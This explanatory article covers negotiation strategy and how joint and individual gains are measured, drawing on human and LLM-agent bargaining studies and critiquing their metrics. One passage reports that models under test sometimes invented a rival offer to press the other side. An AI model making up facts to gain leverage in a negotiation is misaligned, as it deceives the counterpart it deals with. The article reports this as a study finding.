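# Assertiveness, concession, softness and empathy in negotiation: effects on joint gains and on each side's gains

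## What counts as a joint gain and what as an individual gain?

In a negotiation, parties who are free to refuse look for terms they will all accept. For example, a buyer and a seller haggle over a used car, a union and an employer settle wages and shifts, or two companies draw up a supply contract. Some negotiators press hard for their own terms. Others concede, keep a soft and undemanding manner, or make an effort to show that they understand the other side. People have long asked which approach gives the best results, and they now also ask this about AI systems that bargain on a user's behalf.

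A negotiating tactic can win its user a larger share of what there is to divide, change the size of the total, or determine whether there is a deal at all. A seller who refuses to lower the price may get more from the buyers who stay but lose the buyers who leave, so whether the refusal worked depends on whether one counts only the completed sales or also the lost ones.

An individual gain is what one side gets from a deal compared with having no deal. The joint gain is the value the deal creates for both sides together, however they divide it. The terms used in published studies can make the two easy to confuse. For example, Huang and Hadfi (2024), in *How Personality Traits Influence Negotiation Outcomes?*, reported lower "joint utility" when simulated buyers and sellers were assertive, but their formula measures how evenly a price divides the gains, not their total size.

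### Reservation prices and the agreement zone

A deal's value to a negotiator depends on what would happen without it. A negotiator's best alternative is the most valuable option left if the talks fail, such as selling to another buyer, taking another job offer or keeping the old car. It sets the reservation price, which is the worst price the negotiator would accept. If a nearby shop will pay 50 for a bicycle, the bicycle's owner has no reason to sell it to a neighbour for 45.

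When the buyer's reservation price is higher than the seller's, the prices between them form the agreement zone, and any price in it leaves both sides at least as well off as their alternatives would. When the buyer's reservation price is lower than the seller's, no such price exists, and both sides are right to break off, however friendly the conversation was.

*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI negotiators, defines each side's gain in the standard way. The buyer's utility is the buyer's reservation price minus the agreed price, and the seller's is the agreed price minus the seller's reservation price. Both are zero if there is no deal. Zero means "no better than the alternative", so a seller with an excellent second offer can walk away with a utility of zero and be content.

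Researchers usually rescale monetary gains so that they can compare sales as different as a bicycle and a house. On the common scale, an individual utility of 0 means a side got its worst acceptable terms, and 1 means it got its ideal terms. Definitions of "ideal" vary. Huang and Hadfi use the seller's listing price and the buyer's private target, while Zhang and colleagues divide each side's gain by the width of the agreement zone, so a side scores 1 when the other settles for its worst acceptable terms.

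### Dividing a total and enlarging it

Two American scholars of industrial relations, Walton and McKersie (1991), gave the two halves of the problem their usual names in *A Behavioral Theory of Labor Negotiations*, first published in 1965. They called competitive behaviour aimed at dividing limited resources "distributive bargaining", and activity that increases the joint gain "integrative bargaining". Looking back in *Negotiating Transformation*, Cutcher-Gershenfeld, McKersie and Walton (1989) described the distributive part as allocating fixed sums and the integrative part as finding common or complementary interests.

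Distributive and integrative bargaining call for different conduct. In distributive bargaining, according to a textbook summary from McGraw Hill, a negotiator tries to settle as close as possible to the other party's resistance point (or reservation price). That means learning the other side's limit while shaping what they believe is possible. Cutcher-Gershenfeld and colleagues describe integrative bargaining as centred on exchanging accurate information. These approaches conflict because a seller who truthfully reveals a minimum price of 50 invites an offer of 51, but two parties who disclose nothing will struggle to find useful trades.

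Their labour cases show both kinds of bargaining. At one International Paper plant, management wanted to phase out extra pay for Sunday work, the union treated Sunday as a matter of principle, and the talks deteriorated in ways that neither side had expected. At Xerox, management planned to subcontract about 150 jobs. The union answered that it could not cooperate in the company's employee-involvement programme while its members lost their jobs, and the two sides set up a study team of hourly workers with six months to look for savings. The team found more than the $3 million needed to keep the work in house, partly through changes to work rules and accounting practice, so the company got its savings and the workers kept their jobs. Without the union's pressure over jobs, there might have been no team.

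Lipsky, Seeber and Avgar (2015), in *From the Negotiating Arena to Conflict Management*, complain that later readers turned this scheme into a choice between two types of negotiation, one good and one crude. Walton and McKersie meant a spectrum, and nearly every real negotiation contains some of each. The terms "distributive" and "integrative" have also come to describe the situation rather than the behaviour. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, call the sale of a chair distributive because only the price is open, and a landlord-tenant negotiation integrative because it covers several issues. In this later sense, a negotiation is distributive when the total is fixed, and integrative when the sides value several issues differently, so that trading can raise the total.

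### One price

Suppose a seller will take no less than 50 and a buyer will pay no more than 100, so the agreement zone is 50 wide. If each side's ideal price is the other side's limit, then at a price p the seller's utility is (p − 50)/50 and the buyer's is (100 − p)/50.

At a price of 75, each side has a utility of 0.5. At 90, the seller has 0.8 and the buyer 0.2. The sum is 1 in both cases, as it is at every price inside the zone, because p cancels when the two expressions are added. A seller who talks the price up from 75 to 90 therefore gains 15 at the buyer's expense without increasing the total. Leaving aside the time and trouble of haggling, the two sides can change the total only by failing to agree, in which case they lose the whole 50.

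Another common way to combine the two utilities is to multiply them. This method goes back to 1950, when the mathematician John Nash showed that, under a short list of reasonable conditions, two rational bargainers should reach the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over no deal. One of those conditions is that the chosen agreement must not depend on the units of either side's scale. Doubling every number on the seller's scale doubles every product, so the same agreement still has the highest product. With a sum, doubling the seller's numbers would give the seller's wishes twice the weight, so a different agreement could come first.

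In the one-price case, if the seller's utility is x, the buyer's is 1 − x and the Nash product is x(1 − x). The product is 0 at both ends of the zone and reaches its maximum of 0.25 in the middle. At a price of 90, it is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Because the sum of the utilities is fixed, the product measures only how even the split is.

Huang and Hadfi call this quantity joint utility. They multiply the two sides' gains and divide by the square of the zone's width. They say it is meant to measure fairness, and they explain it with the same comparison of 0.5 and 0.5 with 0.8 and 0.2. But the name is easy to misread, because the seller who gets 90 instead of 75 cuts joint utility by 36 per cent even though the two sides' total gain stays the same.

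### Two issues

Now suppose the buyer and seller have two issues to settle, such as the delivery date (A) and the payment date (B). On A, getting its way completely is worth 80 to the buyer but only 20 to the seller. On B, it is worth 20 to the buyer and 80 to the seller. If they meet halfway on an issue, each side gets half of what the issue is worth to that side.

The obvious compromise, meeting halfway on both issues, splits the gains equally but leaves both sides with less than they could have. The buyer gets 40 from A and 10 from B, the seller gets 10 and 40, and each ends with 50. If the buyer instead gets all of A and the seller all of B, each ends with 80, and the total rises from 100 to 160. This exchange is called logrolling: each side gives way on the issue that matters less to it in return for the one that matters more. If each side insists on getting its way on the issue it cares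 less about, both end with 20.

So a concession can raise or lower the joint gain, depending on which issue the negotiator concedes. When the buyer gives up B, the buyer loses 20 and the seller gains 80, whereas if the buyer gave up A, the buyer would lose 80 and the seller would gain 20.

Parties who logroll still compete over shares. Starting from 80 each, a greedy buyer might demand A and also a quarter of B. If the seller agrees, the buyer's gain rises to 85 and the seller's falls to 60. The total drops from 160 to 145 because the seller values B four times as much as the buyer does. If the parties could settle in cash instead, a side payment of 5 from the seller would also give the buyer 85, but would leave the seller with 75 and the total at 160.

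Adding an issue can create a deal where there was none. If a seller wants at least 50 for a delivered table and the buyer will pay at most 45, there is no agreement zone. But if the buyer can collect the table at a cost of 2, and this saves the seller 10, the seller can accept as little as 40 and the buyer can pay up to 43. This is a small example of integrative bargaining, which McKersie, quoted by Walsh in *A classic negotiation framework, still applicable after 50 years*, describes as "where you come up with innovative ideas to bridge the gap".

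### Negotiations between AI agents

Much of the recent evidence comes from negotiations in which no human takes part. A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a great deal of text to produce text in reply to text. An LLM agent, here, is a model instructed to exchange messages and offers on behalf of a party. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) lists what the instructions can include: a role, hard limits on price, a formula for utility, a ban on deals with negative utility, advice on opening offers and concessions, and commands for making an offer or sending a message. The agent reasons privately before it acts.

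Two LLM agents negotiate by taking turns. In Huang and Hadfi's set-up, the seller opens with a fixed greeting, and the software passes each message to the other model, which writes the next one. A third model reads every message and records the price on offer and whether the speaker has accepted or walked away. The negotiation ends when one side accepts or refuses, or after 20 rounds, which counts as a failure. Zhang and colleagues instead replace one of the two agents with a simulated counterpart. Fixed formulas set the counterpart's prices and a language model only puts them into words, so differences in results come from the agent under test.

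In these simulations the experimenter sets both sides' limits, and so can calculate each side's gain exactly. That isn't possible in an ordinary sale, where nobody can look up how low the seller would have gone.

The calculation takes more work when there are several issues. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had LLM agents negotiate the sale of a car over ten terms, including price, delivery, warranty and colour. Each agent had private weights for the terms, and its utility ran from 0 at its walk-away point to 1 at its ideal contract. The two utilities added up to 1.096 on average when neither agent knew the other's priorities, and to 1.148 when each had a ranked summary of the other's. But the seller's utility fell in every condition where at least one agent had such information, and the buyer gained more than the total rose. Anyone who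 looked only at the sum would have wrongly concluded that the information helped both agents.

### Four measures and two averages

Negotiation studies report some combination of four outcomes: one side's share, the total value, the Nash product and the deal rate (the proportion of negotiations that end in agreement). An impasse is a negotiation that ends without agreement. The worked examples, on a scale from 0 to 1, show how the first three measures diverge.

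| Outcome | Buyer | Seller | Total | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One price, settled at 75 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| One price, settled at 90 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.16 |
| Two issues, halfway on both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Two issues, each side takes the one it values more | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.64 |
| Two issues, buyer takes both | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Impasse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

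With two issues, the Nash product depends on both the size of the total and how evenly the sides split it, so it rises to 0.64 when they logroll. In a negotiation over price alone, a change in the product can only mean that the split was more even or less even, or that the parties reached an impasse. In a negotiation over several issues, it may mean that the parties found a trade, divided the same total differently, or both.

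Researchers also have to decide how to count negotiations that end without a deal. In the price example, a tough seller might get 0.8 from each deal but drive away half the buyers, while a milder seller gets 0.45 and always closes. The tough seller does better if only completed deals count, but averages just 0.4 if an impasse counts as zero, which is less than the milder seller gets. Buyers then average 0.1 against the tough seller and 0.55 against the milder one. Toughness lowers the average joint gain from 1 to 0.5 entirely through impasses, even though the sum to divide is fixed.

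Zhang and colleagues define expected utility as the deal rate multiplied by the average gain per completed deal, which counts failed negotiations as zero. They ran 13 models through 1,800 negotiations each. Where an agreement zone existed, GLM-5.1 led on completed deals, taking an average of 0.721 of the zone against 0.699 for Claude Opus 4.6. But GLM-5.1 closed 95.1 per cent of these negotiations and Claude Opus 4.6 closed 99.3 per cent, so Claude Opus 4.6 led on expected utility, by 0.694 to 0.686. That lead is smaller than the margin of error on either score, so the two models are practically level once failures count.

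Their table shows a much larger difference for GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model. In completed deals it took 0.363, nearly as much as the 0.387 taken by a mechanical rule that conceded 30 per cent of the remaining distance to its limit with every offer. But the model reached a deal in only 52.2 per cent of the feasible cases, compared with 99.9 per cent for the rule, so the rule earned about twice as much when failures are included.

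A high deal rate does not by itself prove skill. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro had the highest rate of the 13 models, 99.9 per cent, but took only 0.523 of the agreement zone. A third of the negotiations in the test had no agreement zone. In those, any deal is a mistake because at least one side has gone past its own limit, so Zhang and colleagues score them separately.

Whether the average includes failed negotiations can also reverse a finding about manner. Vaccaro and colleagues ran about 120,000 negotiations between LLM agents and rated each agent's instructions for warmth, meaning friendliness and understanding. In the negotiations with several issues, warmer agents earned more points on average across all their negotiations but fewer in the deals they completed. Someone choosing an agent before talks begin needs the average over all negotiations, because they will have to live with the failures.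 The average over completed deals describes the terms an agent gets when it reaches agreement, but it can mislead when used to compare two agents, because counterparts who walked away from one may have reached a deal with the other.

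## What do assertiveness, concession, softness and empathy mean, and how are they measured?

Suppose the owner of a used bicycle wants 90 for it, and a buyer says that is too much. Here is one answer the owner could give under each strategy.

| Strategy | What the owner might say | Price now on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Assertiveness | "I replaced the chain and both tyres last month, and I want 90." | 90 |
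| Concession | "All right, 80." | 80 |
| Softness | "No rush at all. I'm sure we'll find something you're happy with." | 90 |
| Empathy | "You need it for work on Monday and you're worried about repair bills. Is that right?" | 90 |

A concession is a new offer that is worse for the person making it and better for the other side, whatever words come with it. It is the only one of the four that changes the price. Softness is an accommodating, undemanding manner, and empathy is showing an understanding of the other side's needs and feelings, so both are mainly ways of talking. Assertiveness can be expressed through words or offers. The owner can press for 90 by giving reasons, or can repeat 90 until the buyer gives in.

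A negotiator can speak gently without lowering the price, or lower it while being rude. One owner might say, "I know 90 is a lot on a student's budget, and I'm sorry, but I can't go lower." Another might say, "Fine, 80, and stop wasting my time." The first owner sounds softer, but the second charges 10 less. An experimenter who asks people to "be soft" and records only the final price can't know whether their manner or their concessions produced the result.

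### One scale or two

People often place negotiators on a single scale from soft to hard. Roger Fisher and William Ury began with that scale in *Getting to Yes*, their best-selling manual from the early 1980s. As *Negotiating Styles* summarizes it, their soft bargainer treats the other side as friends, aims for agreement and makes concessions to cultivate the relationship. Their hard bargainer treats the other side as adversaries, aims for victory and demands concessions as a condition of the relationship. Both descriptions combine how a negotiator treats people with how they handle concessions.

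Fisher and Ury recommended a different style, principled bargaining, which separates a friendly manner from a willingness to concede. In a passage reproduced in LitCharts' *Soft Negotiation Quotes in Getting to Yes*, they call it "hard on the merits, soft on the people". The negotiator looks for mutual gains and, where interests conflict, insists on a fair standard that neither side controls. A principled bicycle owner would be friendly throughout and propose the going rate for similar bicycles. This owner doesn't fit on the soft-to-hard scale, because they have a soft manner but lower their price only if the going rate turns out to be below it.

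Mnookin, Peppet and Tulumello (1996), in *The Tension Between Empathy and Assertiveness*, replaced the single scale with two dimensions. They defined assertiveness as articulating and advocating one's own interests. In their definition, empathy has two parts. The negotiator tries to see the situation through the other negotiator's eyes (perspective taking), then expresses that view without judgement and in a way the other person can correct. Empathy requires neither sympathy nor agreement, so the owner who mentions the buyer's repair bills has promised nothing and can still ask for 90.

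They argue that empathy helps negotiators both enlarge the total and divide it. A negotiator who knows what the other side cares about can propose trades that suit both sides. The same knowledge helps in claiming a share, and they compare this to playing chess while knowing the opponent's moves in advance. For example, an owner who has worked out that the buyer needs transport by Monday has a reason to hold out for 90. Telling the other side what one has understood also helps, because people in a dispute usually want to feel heard and because it exposes mistakes. A negotiator may easily assume that a counterpart who arrives late did so on purpose or is always late, and checking that assumption may prevent a quarrel.

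Many people nevertheless experience empathy and assertiveness as incompatible. They expect the empathetic negotiator to accommodate and the assertive one to compete. *Social Decentering*, a later book, describes in its account of this work how a negotiator can combine the two by showing understanding without agreeing, and expecting the same in return when stating their own interests.

The argument that assertiveness and empathy are separate dimensions is logically convincing, but it depends partly on how empathy is defined. Mnookin and colleagues exclude sympathy from empathy, so understanding the buyer can't by itself commit the owner to a lower price. In practice, though, an owner who listens closely to a buyer's troubles may start to share the buyer's worry and lose the will to insist, and only evidence can show how often that happens. Psychologists treat perspective taking and feeling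 with another person as separate abilities, so researchers who study "empathy" need to state which they measured.

The dual concern model, which Dean Pruitt and Jeffrey Rubin set out in 1986, also has two dimensions, but they are motives: concern for one's own outcome and concern for the other side's. Each combination predicts a strategy:

- High concern for oneself and low concern for the other leads to contending, which means trying to impose one's own terms.
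- Low concern for oneself and high concern for the other leads to yielding.
- High concern for both leads to problem solving, the search for terms that serve both sides well.
- Low concern for both leads to inaction.

Motives are harder to observe than statements or offers. A con artist who describes a victim's hopes accurately but cares nothing for them would show high empathy by Mnookin and colleagues' definition, while Pruitt and Rubin would classify the behaviour as contending. *A Test of the Motivations Underlying Choice of Conflict Strategies* (1999) examined people's motives for choosing a strategy. The two concerns predicted dominating and obliging, which correspond to contending and yielding, and the regressions accounted for up to 41 per cent of the variance. The concerns did not predict avoiding, compromising or integrating (the counterpart of problem solving) in the way the model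 requires. The model is therefore better supported as a classification when one concern is high and the other low than when both are high or both are low.

The four strategies fall in different places in these schemes.

| Strategy | Soft-to-hard scale | Fisher and Ury | Mnookin and colleagues | Dual concern model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertiveness | Hard end | Hard, or principled if it rests on a fair standard | High assertiveness, any level of empathy | Contending or problem solving |
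| Concession | Soft end | Soft if made to please, principled if a standard calls for it | On neither dimension | Yielding, or problem solving if part of a trade |
| Softness | Soft end | Soft or principled | Low assertiveness, any level of empathy | Often yielding, but the manner doesn't settle it |
| Empathy | Soft end | Soft on the people | High empathy, any level of assertiveness | Fits any strategy except inaction |

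Concession fits the two-dimensional schemes worst. Mnookin and colleagues describe what negotiators express, and Pruitt and Rubin describe what negotiators want, but a concession such as a price cut could come from generosity, weakness or a planned exchange.

The law professor Andrea Kupfer Schneider doubts that such labels suit whole people. In *Teaching a New Negotiation Skills Paradigm*, she describes a negotiator who is warm, asks about the other side's interests, concedes slowly, finds useful trades, takes the larger share of the gains, refuses to move on the delivery date and finally splits the difference on insurance costs. This person is collaborative, competitive and compromising within one negotiation. She also points out that a competitive negotiator can be completely pleasant, and suggests that the most effective ones may be "friendly, ethical, and very firm". Researchers can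 avoid the problem by labelling single moves instead of whole people.

### Classifying a move by its effect

In *Let's dans! An analytic framework of negotiation dynamics and strategies* (2011), Hindriks, Jonker and Tykhonov classify each offer by how it changes both sides' utility compared with the same negotiator's previous offer, ignoring wording and intention. The six classes are concession, selfish, nice, fortunate, unfortunate and silent.

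The earlier example with two issues can illustrate all six. The delivery date (A) is worth 80 to the buyer and 20 to the seller, and the payment date (B) is worth 20 to the buyer and 80 to the seller. Suppose the buyer's last offer was to meet halfway on both issues, which would give each side 50.

| Buyer's next offer | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep half of A, give up B | 40 | 90 | Concession |
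| Keep half of A, take all of B | 60 | 10 | Selfish |
| Take five-eighths of A, give up B | 50 | 87.5 | Nice |
| Take all of A, give up B | 80 | 80 | Fortunate |
| Give up A, take all of B | 20 | 20 | Unfortunate |
| Repeat the last offer | 50 | 50 | Silent |

The buyer who asks for all of A may sound assertive, but the offer leaves the seller 30 better off. Giving up A harms both sides, even if the buyer sincerely means to concede. When price is the only issue, one side's gain is the other's loss, so every move is a concession, a selfish move or a silent move.

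Hindriks and colleagues illustrate an unfortunate move with a real example from a well-known case study of talks between a police union and a city. The two sides disagreed on almost everything, but both wanted to dismiss the police commissioner. If either side had offered to let him stay as a concession, both would have lost. In earlier experiments, people and a concession-making program both made unfortunate moves, though people made fewer.

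This method gives the cleanest definition of a concession, but it requires knowing both sides' utilities, so it suits experiments better than ordinary sales.

### The concession curve

Two negotiators can concede the same amount at very different times. Faratin, Sierra and Jennings wrote formulas for when to concede in *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents* (1998). They were designing software agents for a British Telecom process in which departments negotiated over the price, quality and timing of work on a customer's network. Some of the agents' tactics responded to scarce resources, some imitated the opponent, and others depended on the time left before a deadline.

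In its simplest form, the time-dependent rule for a buyer is:

offer at time t = opening offer + (limit − opening offer) × (t/T)^(1/e)

T is the deadline, and the exponent 1/e sets the shape of the curve. For example, a buyer might open at 60 and be willing to pay at most 94.

| Share of time used | e = 0.2 | e = 1 | e = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| 25% | 60.0 | 68.5 | 85.8 |
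| 50% | 61.1 | 77.0 | 89.6 |
| 75% | 68.1 | 85.5 | 92.1 |
| 100% | 94.0 | 94.0 | 94.0 |

When e is 0.2, the exponent is 5. Halfway through the negotiation, (1/2)^5 is about 0.03, so the buyer has given up 3 per cent of the range and offers about 61. When e is 5, the exponent is 0.2 and (1/2)^0.2 is about 0.87, so the buyer already offers about 90 at the same point.

*A Service-Oriented Negotiation Model between Autonomous Agents*, the companion paper by Sierra, Faratin and Jennings, calls a tactic "Boulware" when the parameter is below 1 and "Conceder" when it is above 1. Boulware was a General Electric executive known for making one offer and refusing to change it. *LLM Rationalis?*, by Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), prints the same curve with the names swapped, so that values below 1 mean early concession. That is a mistake, because the paper's own formula also gives an offer of 61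 halfway through when e is 0.2. The mistake doesn't affect the paper's results, which rest on a different curve, but an agent built from its description would concede early when it was meant to concede late, and vice versa.

All the buyers in the table reach 94 if the talks last until the deadline, so the labels describe when buyers concede, not how much they are prepared to concede. The timing still affects the price. Suppose the seller starts at 110 and comes down steadily to 70 by the same deadline. The early conceder's offers meet the seller's at about 90, roughly halfway through, and the late conceder's meet them at about 76, after 86 per cent of the time has passed.

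In this model, waiting carries no risk. Sierra and colleagues prove that two time-dependent agents with overlapping price ranges and the same deadline always reach a deal, because both offer their limits at the deadline. A human seller might find another buyer before then. The proof doesn't cover agents that only imitate each other, and two such agents could negotiate forever.

Labelling negotiators from their offers is also difficult because each side responds to the other. Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker note in *Towards a Quantitative Concession-Based Classification Method of Negotiation Strategies* that willingness to concede depends in large part on the opponent. A negotiator may look generous against one opponent and stubborn against another who never concedes.

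### Measuring rigidity

The one-parameter curve can't describe someone who holds firm, then moves quickly, then holds firm again. Shah and colleagues therefore fitted an S-shaped curve to each negotiator's offers:

offer at turn x = d + b × tanh(ax − c)

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1, steeply in the middle and slowly at the ends. Here d is the centre of the offers, b is half the distance the negotiator moves, a is the pace and c sets the timing. The "Concession-Rigidity Index" is 1 − 1.32/(|a|T), where T is the total number of turns. A value near 1 is meant to show that the negotiator conceded in a short burst and kept the same offer the rest of the time, and a value near 0 that the concessions were spread over the whole conversation.

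They applied this to the sale of a house with an asking price of $240,000. The seller would accept as little as $225,000, and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. They compared existing records of human negotiations with 100 negotiations for each of four small OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025, with the same model playing both sides. When the parties could write freely, the median price in the human negotiations was $230,000, the middle of the agreement zone. The median for both GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini was $225,000, which gives the buyer the whole gain. The medians for o4-mini and GPT-4.1-nano were $226,300 and $228,500.

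Human buyers had a median index of 0.64 over about 5.6 turns, or roughly two turns of active concession. The buyer played by GPT-4.1-mini had an index of 0.008, which Shah and colleagues read as a sign of over-compliance. But its offers centred on $225,000 and its median deal was also $225,000, so it probably hardly moved and got the best price available. The index uses the pace of concessions and leaves out their size, b, so an almost flat line of offers can score as low as a long series of generous ones. Shah and colleagues propose a revised index meant to include size, but it divides the speed of concession by its peak, so b cancels out. The offers themselves are a better guide to who gave ground.

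### From conversation to labels

Softness and empathy can't be measured from prices, so researchers look for them in what negotiators say. The traditional method is human coding, in which researchers define a list of strategies and readers assign them to each turn of a conversation. *Let's Negotiate! A Survey of Negotiation Dialogue Systems* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes several such lists. One belongs to CaSiNo, a collection of 1,030 conversations in which campsite neighbours divide food, water and firewood. Its labels include asking about the other side's preferences, coordinating on an offer that benefits both, and empathy.

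Another list, which covers ways of resisting persuasion, uses the heading "empowerment" for both restating one's own preference and trying to make the other person feel guilty through self-pity. An owner who says "I really need the money this month" may sound soft, but is holding out for 90 as firmly as one who praises the new tyres. A coder who labels only the tone would miss that both owners are resisting a lower price.

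Other researchers ask people for an overall rating. In *Shattering Negotiation Myths*, Schneider (2002) had lawyers rate other lawyers' negotiating styles and effectiveness. Lawyers have seen how their colleagues behave in real cases, which a laboratory can't reproduce. But when the same person rates both style and effectiveness, a general liking or dislike can affect both ratings and make pleasant negotiators look more successful than they are. In their large competition, Vaccaro and colleagues used a language model to score agents' instructions for warmth and dominance. In *What's Sex Got to Do with It*, Schneider (2019) complains that most empirical studies of people measure only assertiveness, so there is more evidence about it than about the softer skills.

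A newer method lets a language model invent the labels. Shah and colleagues did this in four stages:

1. GPT-4.1 read each turn while playing four experts (an economist, a statistician, a linguist and a cognitive scientist) who discussed what strategy the speaker was using. This produced 72 different labels. Human evaluators found them more accurate and more varied than labels from simpler prompts.
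2. Another model turned each label into a list of numbers, so that labels with similar meanings had similar numbers. A clustering program then merged the closest labels step by step. Shah and colleagues stopped at 22 clusters, using standard measures of how compact and how well separated the clusters were.
3. People merged clusters that overlapped, corrected mistakes and removed noise, which left 12 categories.
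4. Three people independently checked a sample of the results.

Without a fixed list, the model can pick up a tactic that nobody expected, but similar wording doesn't guarantee a useful category. One of the 12 categories, "Anchoring & Gradual Concession", combines an ambitious opening offer with giving ground. Another, "Rapport Building & Expectation Management", combines friendliness with what may be a firm message about price. Neither category can show whether assertiveness, concession or softness produced a result.

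Shah and colleagues found much less variety in the models' strategies than in people's. "Active Listening & Empathetic Probing" made up 30 per cent of the human strategies and under 5 per cent for every model. Anchoring with gradual concession made up half of GPT-4.1-nano's strategies and 34 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's. GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini relied more on building rapport. At one point Shah and colleagues call anchoring the top human strategy, at 18 per cent, which can't be right if listening made up 30 per cent. They also report logrolling in 6 per cent of cases when o4-mini was the buyer, though the parties were scored on price alone. Either the model brought other terms into the conversation or the label was wrong.

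### How much the labels can support

Labellers sometimes agree by chance. Fleiss's kappa, a common measure of reliability, corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the agreement observed, then dividing by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The three people in Shah and colleagues' check reached 0.67, which Shah and colleagues call moderate. If two labellers would agree 20 per cent of the time by chance, a kappa of 0.67 means they actually agreed about 74 per cent of the time.

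Agreement between the model and the human checkers averaged 0.62. Shah and colleagues don't say whether this is a kappa or the share of labels that matched. If it is the share, and the human labels are correct, 38 per cent of the model's labels are wrong.

As a rough calculation, suppose errors on that scale were spread evenly over the other 11 categories. A strategy that negotiators used 30 per cent of the time would then be recorded 21 per cent of the time, and one that they used 5 per cent of the time would be recorded about 6 per cent of the time. A strategy that nobody used would still be recorded about 3.5 per cent of the time.

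The gap in active listening is therefore too large for random errors to explain. A consistent bias could still inflate it, for example if GPT-4.1 detected empathy more readily in people's informal messages than in the polished text of other OpenAI models. Small differences are much weaker evidence. Shah and colleagues report that o4-mini invented an alternative offer 7 per cent of the time, GPT-4.1-nano 5 per cent and people 3 per cent, but mislabelling alone could produce a rate as low as 3 per cent. Researchers can test for this tactic better by comparing each claim about a rival offer with the instructions the negotiator received than by relying on a strategy label.

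## What did the buyer-seller simulation that compared these strategies find?

Huang and Hadfi also had a language model label negotiators' strategies, then related the labels to the price of each deal. Across 1,499 simulated sales, assertiveness was associated with better results for sellers, worse results for buyers and lower "joint utility". Accommodation and concession were associated with higher joint utility. The main results come from the June 2023 version of GPT-4, an early model by current standards.

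These findings are only weak support for advising sellers to press and buyers to be soft. A buyer may have become assertive because the seller wouldn't move, and joint utility in this study isn't the total value of a deal. The study has better evidence on the effect of personality, because Huang and Hadfi assigned each agent's personality at random.

### The simulated sales

Huang and Hadfi took 60 items from CraigslistBargain, a collection of human bargaining dialogues about goods such as phones, furniture, bikes and cars. Each item had a description, a seller's list price and a buyer's target price. They ran about 25 conversations per item.

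The seller agent received the description and the list price, with instructions to bargain for a higher price. The buyer agent received the target price, with instructions to bargain for a lower one, though it could pay more "if the item is really good or there are other perks". Neither agent knew the other's price or had a limit at which it should walk away.

Each agent also had a personality based on the Big Five, a standard psychological model that describes people by their openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry). For each trait, the software drew one of six levels at random, from strongly negative to strongly positive, and picked three matching adjectives. The prompt might describe a highly agreeable agent as "very generous" and a slightly disagreeable one as "a bit stingy". It ended by telling the agent to reflect this personality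 in the negotiation.

Conversations could last up to 20 rounds but averaged about seven. They had slightly fewer rounds than the human dialogues in the collection but two and a half times as many words (272 against 109). People spent time on greetings and small talk, while the agents usually went straight to the bargaining.

In one conversation, a highly disagreeable seller listed an iPhone at $160, and a slightly agreeable buyer aimed to pay $144. The buyer mentioned a tight budget and an elderly parent who needed the phone, said they respected the seller's position, and offered $150. The seller mocked the story about the parent and repeated the $160 price, which the buyer eventually paid.

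### How the study scores a price

Huang and Hadfi score each agreed price with three formulas:

- seller's utility = (price − seller's limit) / (list price − seller's limit)
- buyer's utility = (buyer's limit − price) / (buyer's limit − target price)
- joint utility = (price − seller's limit) × (buyer's limit − price) / (buyer's limit − seller's limit)²

The limits are the two reservation prices. The agents had none, so Huang and Hadfi added them for scoring by assuming that the agreement zone covers 70 per cent of the distance between the target price and the list price. For example, if the buyer's target is $60 and the list price is $100, the zone is $28 wide. If it sits in the middle, it runs from $66 to $94.

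| Price | Seller's utility | Buyer's utility | Sum | Joint utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $70 | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.12 |
| $80 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| $90 | 0.71 | 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.12 |
| $100 | 1.00 | −0.18 | 0.82 | −0.26 |

The buyer's and seller's utilities add up to 0.82 at every price, apart from rounding, so joint utility halves between $80 and $90 only because the split becomes less even. Moving from one price in the table to another never makes both sides better off. Yet when Huang and Hadfi discuss the results, they write that collaborative strategies are "more beneficial for achieving mutual gains".

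The scores also depend on where the researchers put the limits. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a later study from the same university, uses the same utility formulas but assumes a narrower zone, which for this item would run from $72 to $88. At a price of $90, the buyer has a utility of 0.12, a gain, under the earlier study's limits and −0.07, a loss, under the narrower ones.

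Agents that don't know their limits will sometimes exceed them. Both of Huang and Hadfi's example deals fall outside a centred zone. The iPhone sold at its list price, which always gives a joint utility of −0.26. The other item, a stereo speaker with a list price of $50 and a buyer's target of $30, sold for $60. By the formulas, the seller's utility was 1.59, the buyer's was −0.76 and their joint utility was −1.79. Huang and Hadfi attribute offers outside the range to hallucination, but the only figure the buyer had was a target it was allowed to exceed.

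A few deals like the speaker sale could lower an average considerably. If one in ten assertive negotiations scored −1.79 and the rest scored the same as other negotiations, say 0.2, the assertive average would fall from 0.2 to about 0.

### The coefficients

The separate GPT-4 model that tracked the offers also described each speaker's strategy in its own words. Huang and Hadfi grouped the strategy names that occurred more than 20 times into categories by hand. The conversations contained roughly 10,600 messages, so a name could be included if it appeared in about one message in 500.

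They then ran linear regressions of utility on the strategy categories. A regression of this kind estimates how much higher or lower the utility tends to be when a strategy appears, allowing for the other strategies in the model. These are the coefficients they give in the text, with a dash where they give none:

| Strategy | Joint utility | Seller's utility | Buyer's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertiveness | −0.261 or −0.45 | +0.23 | −0.11 |
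| Concession | +0.093 | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| Accommodation | +0.125 | – | – |
| Softness | – | – | +0.06 |
| Empathy | – | −0.13 | +0.03 |

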